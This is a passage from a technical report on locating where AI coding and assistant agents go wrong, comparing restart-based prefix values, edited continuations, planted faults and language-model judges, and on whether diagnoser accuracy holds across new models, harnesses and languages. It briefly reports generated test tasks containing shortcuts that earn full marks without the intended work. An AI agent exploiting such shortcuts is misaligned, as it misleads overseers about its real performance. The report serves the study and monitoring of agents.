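A label can refer to any of three steps. The symptom is the step where the failure first becomes visible, for example in an error message or a failing test. The first mistake is the earliest thought or action that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. The cause, as Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the word in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, is the step after which the agent was unlikely to succeed.

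In one of their runs, these fall on three different steps. A coding agent had to fix a spacing bug in the subfigures of matplotlib, a Python plotting library. It confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the code for the SubFigure class. At step 6 it searched for a different class, GridSpec, reasoning that this class must handle the spacing. It stated this wrong diagnosis in full at step 17, made its first edit at step 23 and saw the first sign of failure at step 31. The run ended at step 57.

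The agent's chance of fixing the bug fell sharply at step 6. When Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from the end of step 5, it fixed the bug in 9 of 32 attempts, but when they restarted it from the end of step 6, it failed in all 32. The symptom appeared at step 31. Three of the four language-model judges in the study chose step 17 as the first mistake, and the fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed.

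The thought behind the search seems to have mattered, since it committed the agent to the wrong class. The search itself was harmless. A strict reader could call that thought the first mistake, but it looks like an ordinary guess until someone measures its effects.

### Measuring where the chance of success drops

Shen and colleagues call the chance of success from a given point in a run its prefix value:

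V(h_t) = probability that the agent succeeds, given the history h_t and the remaining budget B − t

Here h_t is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, and B is the total number of steps it is allowed. They estimate V as follows.

1. Start a fresh copy of the software environment and rerun the recorded commands in order. After each command, compare the output and the changed files with the record, and discard the run if they differ.
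2. Save the environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that.
3. From each saved point, give the agent the messages it had received so far and let it continue eight times, with new random seeds and only the steps it had left.
4. Grade every attempt with the task's own tests. The share that passes is the estimate of V.
5. Where V falls by at least 0.25 between two saved points, test the midpoint and keep halving the gap until the drop lies between consecutive steps. Then increase the number of attempts on each side of the largest drop to 32.

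The drop in the chance of success at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). A failed run ends with V at 0, so its drops add up to its initial chance of success, and each step's drop can serve as its share of the blame. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The point of no return is the earliest step from which V stays below 0.15 with 95% confidence at each point measured.

Here are some of the measurements for the matplotlib run.

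| Restarted after | What the agent had just done | Successes | Estimated V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Nothing yet | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Step 5 | Read the SubFigure class | 9 of 32 | 0.28 |
| Step 6 | Turned to GridSpec | 0 of 32 | 0 |
| Step 17 | Stated the wrong diagnosis | 1 of 16 | 0.06 |
| Step 30 | Begun editing the code | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Step 49 | Run a test that passed | 0 of 16 | 0 |

If step 6 had made no difference, all nine successes would fall on the earlier side about once in 1,000 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the procedure searches for the largest drop. The first row shows how noisy eight attempts can be. Two of the agent's eight original runs at this task had succeeded, so its true chance at the start was presumably above zero. To limit the effect of this noise, the study fits a curve that cannot rise, which puts this run's starting value at 0.18.

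### What the labels marked

Shen and colleagues applied this test to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check each fix. They ran two agents, based on the open-weight models Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, eight times on every task, and measured curves for 47 failed runs of the first agent and 60 of the second. Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read each failed run and named the first mistake, or answered that there was none.

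On the first agent's runs, the judges named a step 162 times. In 107 of those cases (66%), the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at that step. For the second agent, the figure was 63%. The 162 labels are not independent, because the two GPT-6 models nearly always chose the same step. Counting each step once gives a similar result, with no drop at 64 of 95 steps (67%).

The 66% is uncertain because the study usually made only 16 attempts on each side of a label. When V is near 0.5, the standard error of the measured drop is about 0.18. A real drop of 0.1 could easily be missed, and a step that changed nothing would appear to lower V in slightly under half of cases. So V may have dropped slightly at some of the 66%, and some of the drops measured at the other 34% are probably noise. Large drops are harder to miss, and the study found a drop of 0.2 or more at only 9 of the 162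 labels.

Only seven of the 162 labels marked the decisive step. Sixty-seven came before the decisive drop in V, often at a step that looked wrong but did the agent no harm. Another 43 came after the point of no return, when V could hardly fall any further.

That last count is weaker evidence than it looks because the decisive step is hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found exactly the same decisive step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half or more of the loss. In one run on sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over about twenty steps while it pursued a wrong idea. No label that names only one step can describe this kind of failure well.

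The labels still carried some information. The step a GPT-6 judge labelled, together with the steps immediately before and after it, accounted for 16% of the total loss on average, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step and its neighbours. One of the judges' best results came from a run on Django, a web framework. V fell from 7 of 32 to 1 of 32 at a step where the agent's own test script crashed, and both GPT-6 judges marked exactly that step.

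There is much less evidence about human labels. One annotator with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs without seeing the outcomes, the curves or the judges' answers. The annotator found no mistake in seven runs and marked a step in the other 23. Ten of those steps had enough restarts on both sides for a test, and V did not drop at five of them. With only ten labels, the true share of steps without a drop could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Three of the ten showed a statistically significant drop, compared with 13 of the judges' 162, so the annotator may have done better than the judges. Because there was only one annotator, it is unclear how much of the result is particular to that person.

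The judges also marked mistakes in successful runs. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs of the first agent in with the failures. The two GPT-6 judges each marked a mistake in eight of them, GPT-5.5 in four and o3 in three. Both GPT-6 judges also marked a mistake in each of ten successful runs by the second agent. The human annotator marked one of those ten runs. A successful run can contain an error that the agent later corrects, but the prompt limited the judges to errors that contributed to a wrong outcome and let them answer that there were none.

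### What restarting gained

The study also calculated how much a control system would gain by abandoning a run partway and restarting the task with the remaining steps. The measured restart point is the first step at which a fresh start is worth at least 0.10 more than continuing. Restarting there raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

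Much of this contrast comes from how the calculation treats successful runs. Shen and colleagues had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a system using measured values would never restart a run that was going to succeed. They assumed that a system using a judge would restart successful runs as often as the judge had marked a mistake in one. On failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label gave a success rate of 0.32, slightly better than the 0.29 at the measured restart point. The labels therefore do worse overall because judges mark mistakes in too many successful runs, and the measured values do better partly because the calculation assumes they cause no false alarms. In practice they would cause some, since a run with a V of 0.25 still succeeds a quarter of the time and restarting such runs gives up those successes.

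A check with real restarts avoids this problem because it compares restarting with continuing from the same point. Shen and colleagues ran 240 fresh attempts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. The attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

This average combines two different groups of runs. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so any apparent advantage is luck. According to the study's per-run results, fresh attempts at those 13 succeeded 26% of the time, close to the 27% estimated for continuing. In the other 17 runs, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. Restarting at a measured point therefore seems to help when the agent has already gone wrong. The study did not run real restarts at the judges' labels, so the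 evidence that those labels performed poorly comes only from the calculation.

### Editing the suspected step

A restart shows where an agent went wrong but not what would have corrected it. Ma and colleagues test possible corrections by changing the suspected step. Their system, DoVer, splits a failed run into its separate attempts at the task and asks a language model what went wrong in each. It then rewrites the lead agent's plan or instruction at that point, keeps everything before it, and runs the agents from there three times.

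DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the new instruction but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing.

Across three sets of web and general assistant tasks, DoVer tested 234 diagnoses. It validated 49, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The remaining 123 were inconclusive, usually because the agents did not carry out the edit. In one case, the edit required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

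A refutation is stronger evidence against the edit than against the choice of step, since a better instruction at the same point might have worked. These results also don't test the human labels in Who&When, because the published logs lack the saved state needed to restart a run. Ma and colleagues instead ran the tasks again and diagnosed the new failures.

Validation can also be wrong, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. If an unedited run had a 30% chance of success from the suspected step, at least two of three continuations would succeed 22% of the time, which is close to the 21% of diagnoses that DoVer validated. The agents' unaided chance may have been far lower than 30%, but DoVer doesn't adjust its verdicts for it.

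In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) add the missing comparison. They replace one action and let the agent continue five times, then let it continue five more times with its original action, a set of attempts they call a placebo. The score is the first success rate minus the second. If four of five attempts succeed with the new action and one of five with the original, the diagnosis earns 60 points, rather than the 80 it would earn without the placebo.

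More than one step can pass such a test. In the Lisbon run, either a correct date at step 3 or a rejection by the checker at step 5 could lead to the right booking. A successful edit therefore can't show whether the expert who blames the planner or the one who blames the checker is right. This gives some support to In and colleagues' view that a failure can have several valid attributions.

### Planting a fault at a known step

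Another way to get a trustworthy label is to cause the failure on purpose, as in Who&When Pro. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) do this in *When Failures Propagate* with agents that answer questions by searching documents over several rounds, called hops. They take a run that reached the right answer, corrupt what the agent retrieved at one hop, and let the agent continue from there. The corrupted hop is the reference label.

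Many planted faults did not make the agent fail. In the main experiment, the agent received empty, irrelevant, outdated or false material 584 times and still answered correctly in 83% of cases, often because a later search made up for the bad material. Labelling every planted fault as a cause of failure would have been wrong most of the time. The study scores diagnosers only on the 100 runs that failed. A language-model judge that was given both the log and the correct answer to the question named the corrupted hop in 29 of those runs, no better than guessing among three hops.

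A simple rule blamed the first hop whose documents contained too little of the correct answer. It scored 91% when the fault was at hop 1 but 0% when the fault was at hop 2 or 3, because it blamed hop 1 in 96% of all failures. The rule would have looked excellent on a benchmark with most of its faults near the start.

Pothuru and colleagues also compared two ways of testing a suspected step by repairing it, and their results show that the outcome depends on whether the agent redoes the later steps. If the later steps are left unchanged, the test can miss the real cause. In the Lisbon example, correcting the date at step 3 but keeping the hotel results from the March search would still produce a bad booking. If the agent redoes everything after the repair, the test can wrongly identify an earlier step as the cause. Restarting at step 2, where nothing was wrong, would also give the planner another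 chance to read the date correctly.

The second problem seems to have been severe. When the fault was a single altered fact at hop 2, the method that kept later hops fixed found the right hop in 59% of failures, compared with 14% for the method that regenerated them. Both methods tried hop 1 first and stopped at the first repair that produced a correct answer, so regenerating the run from hop 1 would often have removed the fault at hop 2 by accident.

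Planted faults are also imperfect reference labels. Some of the 100 runs might have failed anyway, because the agents' behaviour varies between runs. Pothuru and colleagues have not yet resumed agents without a fault for comparison. The faults can also look artificial. One replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in a document about a truth commission. A diagnoser could learn to spot such oddities and still miss a plausible mistake like the one in the matplotlib run.

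### Testing whether the same mistake comes back

An explanation such as "the agent forgets to save its work when the task asks for a file" applies to more than one run, so new tasks can test it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds such tasks automatically. A language model examines a failed run and writes down the error, the condition that seems to trigger it and the correct action. It then constructs "sibling" tasks that keep the condition and change the rest. For example, if the agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask for the result of a database query in a different file format.

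The same agent attempts the siblings, and a judge decides whether the same error occurs. An explanation counts as a behaviour of the agent if at least three siblings were tested and the error recurred in at least two thirds of them. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 met this standard. For another 26, the error recurred in some siblings but fewer than two thirds. For 48 it recurred in none, and the remaining 25 had fewer than three siblings.

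The 48 show that rewriting a prompt after reading one failed run is risky. The explanations could still be correct, because an error can ruin one run and still be rare. Recurrence doesn't prove that the suspected condition matters, either. An agent that often forgets to save files will do so in the siblings whatever triggered it the first time. Including some tasks without the condition would test whether it matters.

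Generated tests need checking too. In 565 of the 1,451 rounds of task construction, language-model reviewers found a shortcut that earned full marks without the intended work. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-sol to build the tasks, review them and explain the failures, so if it misunderstood a failure, the error could carry through the whole procedure.

### Where these tests fall short

Prefix values are little help in diagnosing most of the failures in the study. In eight runs of each of the 150 tasks, the first agent always solved 77 tasks and never solved 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, the range Shen and colleagues considered informative. Those tasks produced 84 of the agent's 380 failed runs, or 22%. Another 224 failures came from the tasks it never solved, where V starts near zero and can hardly fall. A person may still be able to explain such a failure, for example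 by pointing out that the agent lacks a tool, but restarting the same agent can't confirm the explanation.

The measure also depends on the agent and its step budget. A stronger agent might recover easily from step 6 of the matplotlib run, and the same agent might recover if it had more steps. When Shen and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten runs with the full budget restored at each restart, the decisive step moved later in four of them. For the second agent it moved later in all ten, and 58% of that agent's continuations ran out of steps. Some of the loss shown in the curves therefore comes from running out of steps, which is useful for deciding when to give up on a run but doesn't identify an error in the agent's reasoning.

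A team can test a random sample of labels without measuring full curves. Testing one label requires only two points on the curve, or 32 continuations at the sample size the study used. A full curve took 331 continuations on average, far too many for routine use.

Exact replay is harder. When Shen and colleagues tried to replay runs, only 74% matched their records. The others differed mostly because they printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens. A restart can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. At a tool failure rate of 20%, the restored copies of each state agreed perfectly with one another, but in 20 of the 24 states they behaved differently from the original run. The saved state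 had left out the random number generator's position, and restoring that position removed every difference. A team should therefore compare a restored run with the original, because comparing two restored copies would not have revealed this problem.

The final grade did not change in any of the 24 states, and estimating V requires only the right odds, not identical behaviour. But errors in the restored state could matter more in systems that depend on the outside world. For example, a test environment can imitate a hotel payment, but the real hotel may have sold the room in the meantime. When *CausalFlow* (2026) can't rerun a web browsing task, it has a language model predict whether a repair would have worked. The evidence for the diagnosis is then once again a model's opinion of a log, which is the problem the test was meant to solve.

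A label can also be useful for a repair even if the agent's chances did not fall at that step. V measures the agent's chance of success without help. By step 17 of the matplotlib run, the agent would almost always fail, so a label there is useless for deciding when to restart. But the agent wrote down its wrong theory at that step, so a developer who reads it knows what to correct. A hint there to look again at SubFigure might have rescued the run. Shen and colleagues did not try such hints, so their results are not evidence against using labels this way.

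A team that wants to use labels for repairs has to test the repairs (covered later in this report), and it needs another control besides the placebo. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that another system, REFLECT, also tested its repairs at the wrong step. If a hint to recheck the date fixes the Lisbon booking equally well at step 2, 3 or 4, the hint is useful, but its success isn't evidence that the diagnoser found the right step.

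## Whether agreement holds for new models, tasks and harnesses

A validation result applies to one version of a diagnoser on one set of runs. After deployment, the agent gets a newer model, customers ask for different things, and the diagnoser is updated. Its agreement with people may not hold after these changes, so the team has to be able to notice if it drops.

### Five ways operation can differ from validation

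The inputs may differ from the labelled runs. For example, if the hotel agent starts selling train tickets, its runs will contain new tools and error messages.

The base rate of failure may differ between validation and deployment. A team might validate the diagnoser on a set in which half the runs failed, then deploy it on an agent that fails one time in twenty.

The meaning of a failure category may change. For example, if a company drops its rule that the agent must confirm each booking with the customer, paying without confirming is no longer a plan adherence failure. The old label would then be wrong for an identical run.

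New tasks may introduce kinds of failure that existing categories don't cover. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026, *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*) translated a benchmark of assistant tasks in simulated apps, such as email and calendars, from English into ten languages. One task concerned calendar events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistakenly used words for job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the English version in all three attempts and failed all three in each of those languages. Categories written for English runs would not include a mistranslated task, so a diagnoser that must choose from them would probably blame the agent.

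A new version of the diagnoser can also give different answers on the same runs, as older and newer judges did in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Even an update that improves accuracy on one dataset can reduce it on another. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Harness, which automatically rewrites a diagnoser's prompts and tools without changing its model. It raised the diagnoser's accuracy at naming the responsible agent from 38% to 57% on the hand-built part of Who&When, but lowered it from 57% to 48% on Who&When Pro.

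Several of these changes usually happen together. A better agent model writes in a different style, fails less often, and fails in ways nobody has labelled.

### How the failure rate changes precision

Suppose a diagnoser flags 90% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. If half of 10,000 runs fail, it flags 4,500 failures and 500 successes, so its precision is 4,500 ÷ 5,000, or 90%. If 5% of the runs fail, it flags 450 of the 500 failures and 950 of the 9,500 successes, so its precision is 450 ÷ 1,400, or about 32%.

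| Share of runs that fail | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0.14 |

The diagnoser is equally good at telling failures from successes in every row. But if nine in ten of the automatic retries it triggered were justified during validation, about two in three would be unnecessary at a failure rate of 5%. To keep a precision of 90% at that rate with the same recall, the diagnoser could flag only about 50 of the 9,500 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5%. Kappa also falls when failures are rarer, so a team shouldn't compare a kappa from a balanced test set with one from operation.

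Datasets such as Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs. A diagnoser tested on them can't raise a false alarm, so the results can't be used to predict its precision at detecting failures.

The table keeps recall at 90% as failures become rarer, but recall may fall too. Suppose half the original failures were obvious and half were subtle, and the diagnoser caught all of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. If a new agent model eliminates the obvious failures, recall falls to 80%, and precision at a 5% failure rate falls to about 30%.

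### Always choosing the most common answer

A high score can disappear on a new source of cases if the system was only giving the most common answer. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, found this problem in a task other than diagnosis. They studied routers that try to send each question to the cheapest of four language models that can answer it. They trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions and tested them on 3,000 more from the same source. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the test questions. The three routers chose correctly for 79.27% to 79.40% of the questions, as did a router given random numbers instead of information about the question.

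The routers' accuracy fell from 78.7% on the original source to 39.2% on medical exam questions. The smallest model could answer only 38.1% of the medical questions, so a router that always chose it would have scored about the same. The routers kept choosing the smallest model, which was now usually the wrong choice, but they probably hadn't become worse at judging questions.

The same thing could happen to a system that decides whether to retry a failed booking, repair it or hand it to a person. If 79% of failures in the validation set were temporary network faults, a system that always retried would be 79% accurate. It would also retry after a payment had gone through. Once the network became more reliable, the system's accuracy would fall sharply even though it behaved the same way.

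Measuring recall for each answer would reveal the problem before deployment. A router that always picks the same one of four models has a recall of 100% for that model and 0% for the others, for an average of 25%. When Garg and Sagtani gave each model equal weight in training, overall accuracy fell to 41.6%, but recall averaged 31%, ranging from 9% to 55%. That is still poor, but this router's choices did depend on the question. Whether it is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. On the original source, 621 of 622 errors were questions sent to a model that was too small.

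### Holding out tasks, models and harnesses

A common way to test a trained diagnoser is to divide the labelled runs at random into training and test sets. If each task has ten runs, some will end up on each side, and the diagnoser can score well by recognising the task. Harder tests keep whole groups out of training:

1. Keep all runs of a task on the same side, so that every test task is new.
2. Leave out every run by one agent model, then repeat with each of the other models.
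3. Leave out every run from one harness, and repeat in the same way.
4. Leave out combinations, such as a new model in a new harness on new tasks.

Testing each change separately shows which one reduces accuracy, while testing them together is closest to what happens when a company replaces its agent. The same precautions apply to a prompted judge. People write its prompt and examples after looking at runs, so they should not see the held-out groups.

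A report should give the average alongside the result for the worst group, with the number of runs in each, because an operator who uses only one harness gains nothing from good results on the others. But when there are several small groups, the lowest score is partly due to chance. If a diagnoser were 80% accurate on every one of eight harnesses and the team labelled 20 runs from each, the lowest of the eight scores would be about 67% on average. A low score in a small group is therefore a reason to label more of its runs before drawing a conclusion.

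### RecordRoute on unseen benchmarks and frameworks

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, ran several of these tests on the same diagnoser, a small trained model also called RecordRoute. It describes each step by the words and short letter sequences in it, and learns by comparing the labelled step with the other steps of the same failed run. The data are 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, across 16 task benchmarks and eight agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses). The failures in these runs come from injected errors.

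| What RecordRoute had not met in training | Correct step | Always naming the last step |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| The whole task benchmark | 82.0% | 49.4% |
| The whole framework | 49.0% | 49.4% |

On new frameworks, RecordRoute does no better overall than a rule that always blames the last step. The results for individual frameworks vary much more.

| Framework left out of training | Runs | RecordRoute | Always naming the last step |
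|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat | 920 | 89.4% | 78.8% |
| Debate | 445 | 85.2% | 45.8% |
| DyLAN | 152 | 81.6% | 0% |
| Magentic-One | 811 | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| MacNet | 261 | 51.0% | 0% |
| SmolAgents | 3,276 | 30.8% | 52.1% |
| AlfAgent | 311 | 27.0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 81 | 12.4% | 0% |

SmolAgents supplies more than half of the runs, so it dominates the overall figure. Leaving it out also removes more than half of the training data, which may explain part of the low score on SmolAgents. On the other seven frameworks together, RecordRoute is right 69% of the time and the last-step rule 46%. Weighting each framework equally gives a third average, 55%. Any of the three averages would badly mislead a team that uses MetaGPT, where RecordRoute does poorly. Not every diagnoser does poorly there, since StepFinder, another trained model in the study, named the right step in 65% of the MetaGPT runs,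 though in none of the AlfAgent runs.

The test on new benchmarks partly overlaps with the test on new frameworks. RecordRoute scored lowest, at 25.4%, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. ALFWorld and the AlfAgent framework each have 311 runs, and these are apparently the same runs. Holding out the tasks therefore also held out the framework, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the low score. Separating the two would require running ALFWorld tasks in another framework, or other tasks in AlfAgent.

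Another experiment in the study suggests why a new framework can be so hard. Duan and colleagues masked the content words and numbers in every step, leaving only punctuation, word lengths and a fixed list of function words and headings. After retraining, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the errors on new tasks. Standardising how the runs marked up code made no difference, so code markup isn't the explanation. RecordRoute may still rely on other aspects of the steps' form, which the framework largely determines. It could also be detecting traces of the method that injected the errors.

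RecordRoute did much worse on errors that agents made on their own. Duan and colleagues trained and tested it on TraceElephant, again with new tasks in the test set, and it found the right step in 59 of 218 runs, or 27.1%. Qwen2.5-14B, an older general model with no training on these labels, found it in 52. The TraceElephant runs are longer, averaging 27 steps rather than six, and there are far fewer to learn from, so natural errors aren't the only difference. Even so, a diagnoser that scores 90.9% on injected errors may not do as well on a team's own failures.

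### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Most transfer tests change the model, task and harness at the same time. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAT, a diagnoser that needs no labelled failures for training. OAT learns how a language model's internal representation of a run changes from step to step when the agent succeeds, then flags the steps in a failed run where the representation departs from the predicted path.

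Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on about 80 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a single agent uses tools. They tested it on failures from MCP-Atlas and Who&When. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.44 on MCP-Atlas and 0.21 on Who&When. The MCP-Atlas agent used Qwen3.5-27B, while the Who&When failures came from teams of agents that used GPT-4o and worked on different tasks.

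The fall in F1 is hard to interpret because the meaning of the labels changed too. Annotators of the MCP-Atlas runs marked every step that contributed to the failure, whereas Who&When marks only the decisive one, so a diagnoser that flags three steps on Who&When can be right about one at most. The score from choosing a single step at random also nearly halved, from 0.26 on MCP-Atlas to 0.14 on Who&When. OAT's AUROC, which here measures how well it ranks labelled steps above the others, rose from 0.63 to 0.76. Neither the fall in F1 nor the rise in AUROC therefore shows that OAT's ability changed.

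Before testing OAT on Who&When, Yeh and colleagues used that dataset's runs, without the labels, to adjust the statistics of their representations to match those from MCP-Atlas. A company could do the same with its own runs, but only after collecting a batch of them, so the result doesn't show how well OAT would work on a new agent's first runs.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report a clearer loss of accuracy. ASCon is a small trained model that combines information about each step, the steps around it and the agent that took it. Many of the labels in its training data, TracerTraj, come from injecting errors and from replaying runs with a changed step. On new TracerTraj runs, ASCon identified the right step 63.3% of the time and the right agent 81.0% of the time. On Who&When, without further training, it identified the right step 20.1% of the time and the right agent 45.7%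 of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also tested untrained judges on both datasets, whose accuracy fell much less than ASCon's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy fell from 32.7% to 22.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 23.3% to 22.8%. ASCon's fell by 43 points, which harder runs alone are unlikely to explain. Most of what it had learned from TracerTraj probably didn't apply to Who&When. The F1 score of a second version, trained on another dataset to name failure categories, also dropped, from 0.38 to 0.07.

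ASCon's answers were still useful as hints. When Jiang and colleagues added its probabilities for each step and agent to DeepSeek's prompt, DeepSeek's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, about twice what either achieved alone. A diagnoser can give the correct step a high probability even when its top choice is wrong, and the judge can then choose among the likely steps by reading the run. A team whose trained diagnoser does badly on a new agent could try adding its probabilities to a judge's prompt before discarding it.

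Su and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence. Their system, CoEvo-RSI, improves a diagnoser in rounds. A larger model rewrites the diagnoser's harness, and then the diagnoser's own model, Qwen3.5-9B, trains on its diagnoses that matched the reference labels. The training data came from TracerTraj, two other datasets and runs the researchers generated themselves. They held out four test sets, using them neither for training nor for choosing between versions of the diagnoser.

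| Test set | Agent accuracy, before and after | Step accuracy, before and after | Best step accuracy of five larger untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 37.9%, 68.4% | 15.5%, 29.3% | 12.1% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 50.0%, 62.2% | 31.8%, 44.7% | 22.2% |
| Who&When Pro | 57.2%, 69.4% | 49.7%, 57.4% | 72.4% |
| TraceElephant | 25.6%, 70.8% | 4.1%, 28.9% | 32.4% |

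Both accuracies improved on all four sets, so CoEvo-RSI learned something that applies beyond its training data. Whether it beats larger models depends on the dataset. It beat all five larger models at finding the step on both parts of Who&When, but the best of them was 15 points ahead on Who&When Pro. A team that had tested only on Who&When would have picked the wrong diagnoser for the other two sets.

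Excluding a benchmark by name from the training data doesn't guarantee that its tasks are new, because other datasets can contain the same tasks. Who&When, for example, takes its tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, which are both public. Before calling a test set unseen, a team should search the training data for the same task texts and harnesses. None of the comparisons above changed the agent's model while keeping the tasks and harness the same, though operators probably make that change most often.

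### Judges on new apps and in new languages

Judges that work from a prompt are not trained on labelled runs, but their agreement with people can still vary with the kind of task. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 phone-operating agents on the same goals in different apps, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m. in several clock apps. The 11 agents that worked from instructions alone succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in an established benchmark's apps and 27.3% in new apps of the same type. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted failures into six categories. The most important were planning, where the agent's strategy was wrong, and grounding, where the strategy was reasonable but the agent acted on the wrong part of the screen.

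People labelled 559 of the failed runs, one person per run. Tran and colleagues report agreement for two sets of app types, and for the simpler question of whether the failure involved planning or grounding at all. Their counts of human labels are enough to calculate the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer.

| | To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars (333 runs) | Messages, files, maps, contacts, clocks (226 runs) |
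|---|---|---|
| Judge, six categories | 48.9%, kappa 0.351 | 39.4%, kappa 0.103 |
| Most common category every time | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Judge, planning or grounding involved | 76.0%, kappa 0.447 | 74.3%, kappa 0.139 |
| "Involved" every time | 61.9% | 84.1% |

On the simpler question, the judge's percent agreement with the human labels was about the same on both sets, but its kappa was lower on the second. Planning or grounding was involved in 84% of the failures in that set, so answering every time that one of them was involved would have beaten the judge by ten percentage points.

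Different annotators labelled different app types, so the difference may only reflect that the judge agreed better with one person than with another. No run has a second human label to check against. The second set also contains only the labels finished by submission, 226 of a planned 519. In a better design, each annotator would label some runs from every app type, and two people would label some of the same runs.

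These results weaken the study's finding that the judge attributed more failures to faulty commands and similar technical problems in the new apps (18.3%) than in the original ones (11.3%). Those figures come from messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, where the judge's agreement with people was poorest. The mix of failures may have changed, or the judge may make different mistakes on unfamiliar screens. Changing the judge also changed the mix. Qwen3-VL-30B agreed with Gemini on the category in only 25.9% of 4,525 runs, with a kappa of 0.056, though it was given at most six screenshots per run and Gemini had access to all of them.

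Human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels much more often in the translated benchmark. An automatic system attributed each failure to the agent, the translation or the grading program. Five reviewers confirmed its label in 128 of 140 cases (91.4%). They saw the label before accepting or rejecting it, so anchoring may have raised the figure.

The 140 cases cover seven languages, an average of 20 each, so agreement in any one language could differ widely from the overall rate. If the system were right in 14 of 20 Japanese cases and 114 of the other 120, overall agreement would still be 91.4%. The Japanese result would be imprecise even if reported separately, because 14 out of 20 has a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. A company that plans to rely on the labels for Japanese cases needs a larger Japanese sample.

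How a team selects failures also affects the mix of causes it finds. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that translation defects account for about 35% of the gap between English and the other languages, and agent failures for 55%. If they had examined only tasks that the agent always solved in English and never in the other language, translation's apparent share would have risen to about 55%. A diagnoser validated on such clear-cut cases would encounter a different mix of causes in use.

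### When old labels still apply

Old labels are most useful for testing a new version of the diagnoser. A team can apply the old and new versions to the labelled runs and compare how well each agrees with the human labels, without labelling more runs. The comparison is no longer valid once someone has used those runs to improve the diagnoser's prompt.

Human labels can sometimes be reused when the inputs change. Caciolai and colleagues translated English runs that people had marked as passed or failed, then used the same marks to test a new judge in ten more languages. For runs whose outcome depended on the judge, kappa ranged from 0.89 for Turkish to 0.97 for English and Mandarin. Reusing the labels is reasonable because a correct translation doesn't change whether the agent did the task. But the translated runs contain the actions of an agent working in English, and agents behaved differently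 in other languages. GPT-5.4 made about 22% more tool calls, and all three agents examined used a smaller share of their calls to change anything. The reused labels can therefore show whether the judge works on translated text, but new labels are needed to test it on runs where the agent worked in another language.

| What changed | How to use the old labels | What to label |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnoser's model or prompt | Compare both versions on the labelled runs | A fresh sample if the team tuned the new version on those runs |
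| The failure rate, but not the kinds of failure | Keep recall and the false-alarm rate, and recalculate precision | A small random sample, as a check |
| The definition of a category | Keep labels for unaffected categories | Old runs that the new definition could affect |
| The agent's model | Check that the diagnoser still catches old failures | A random sample of the new agent's flagged and unflagged runs |
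| The harness, language or type of task | Check that the diagnoser still catches old failures | A separate random sample for each new group |

A supplier may update a model under the same name, or customers may start using the agent for something else, without telling the team. The team can watch for such changes without labels by tracking the length of runs, the mix of tools used and the share of runs the diagnoser flags. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to label a new sample.

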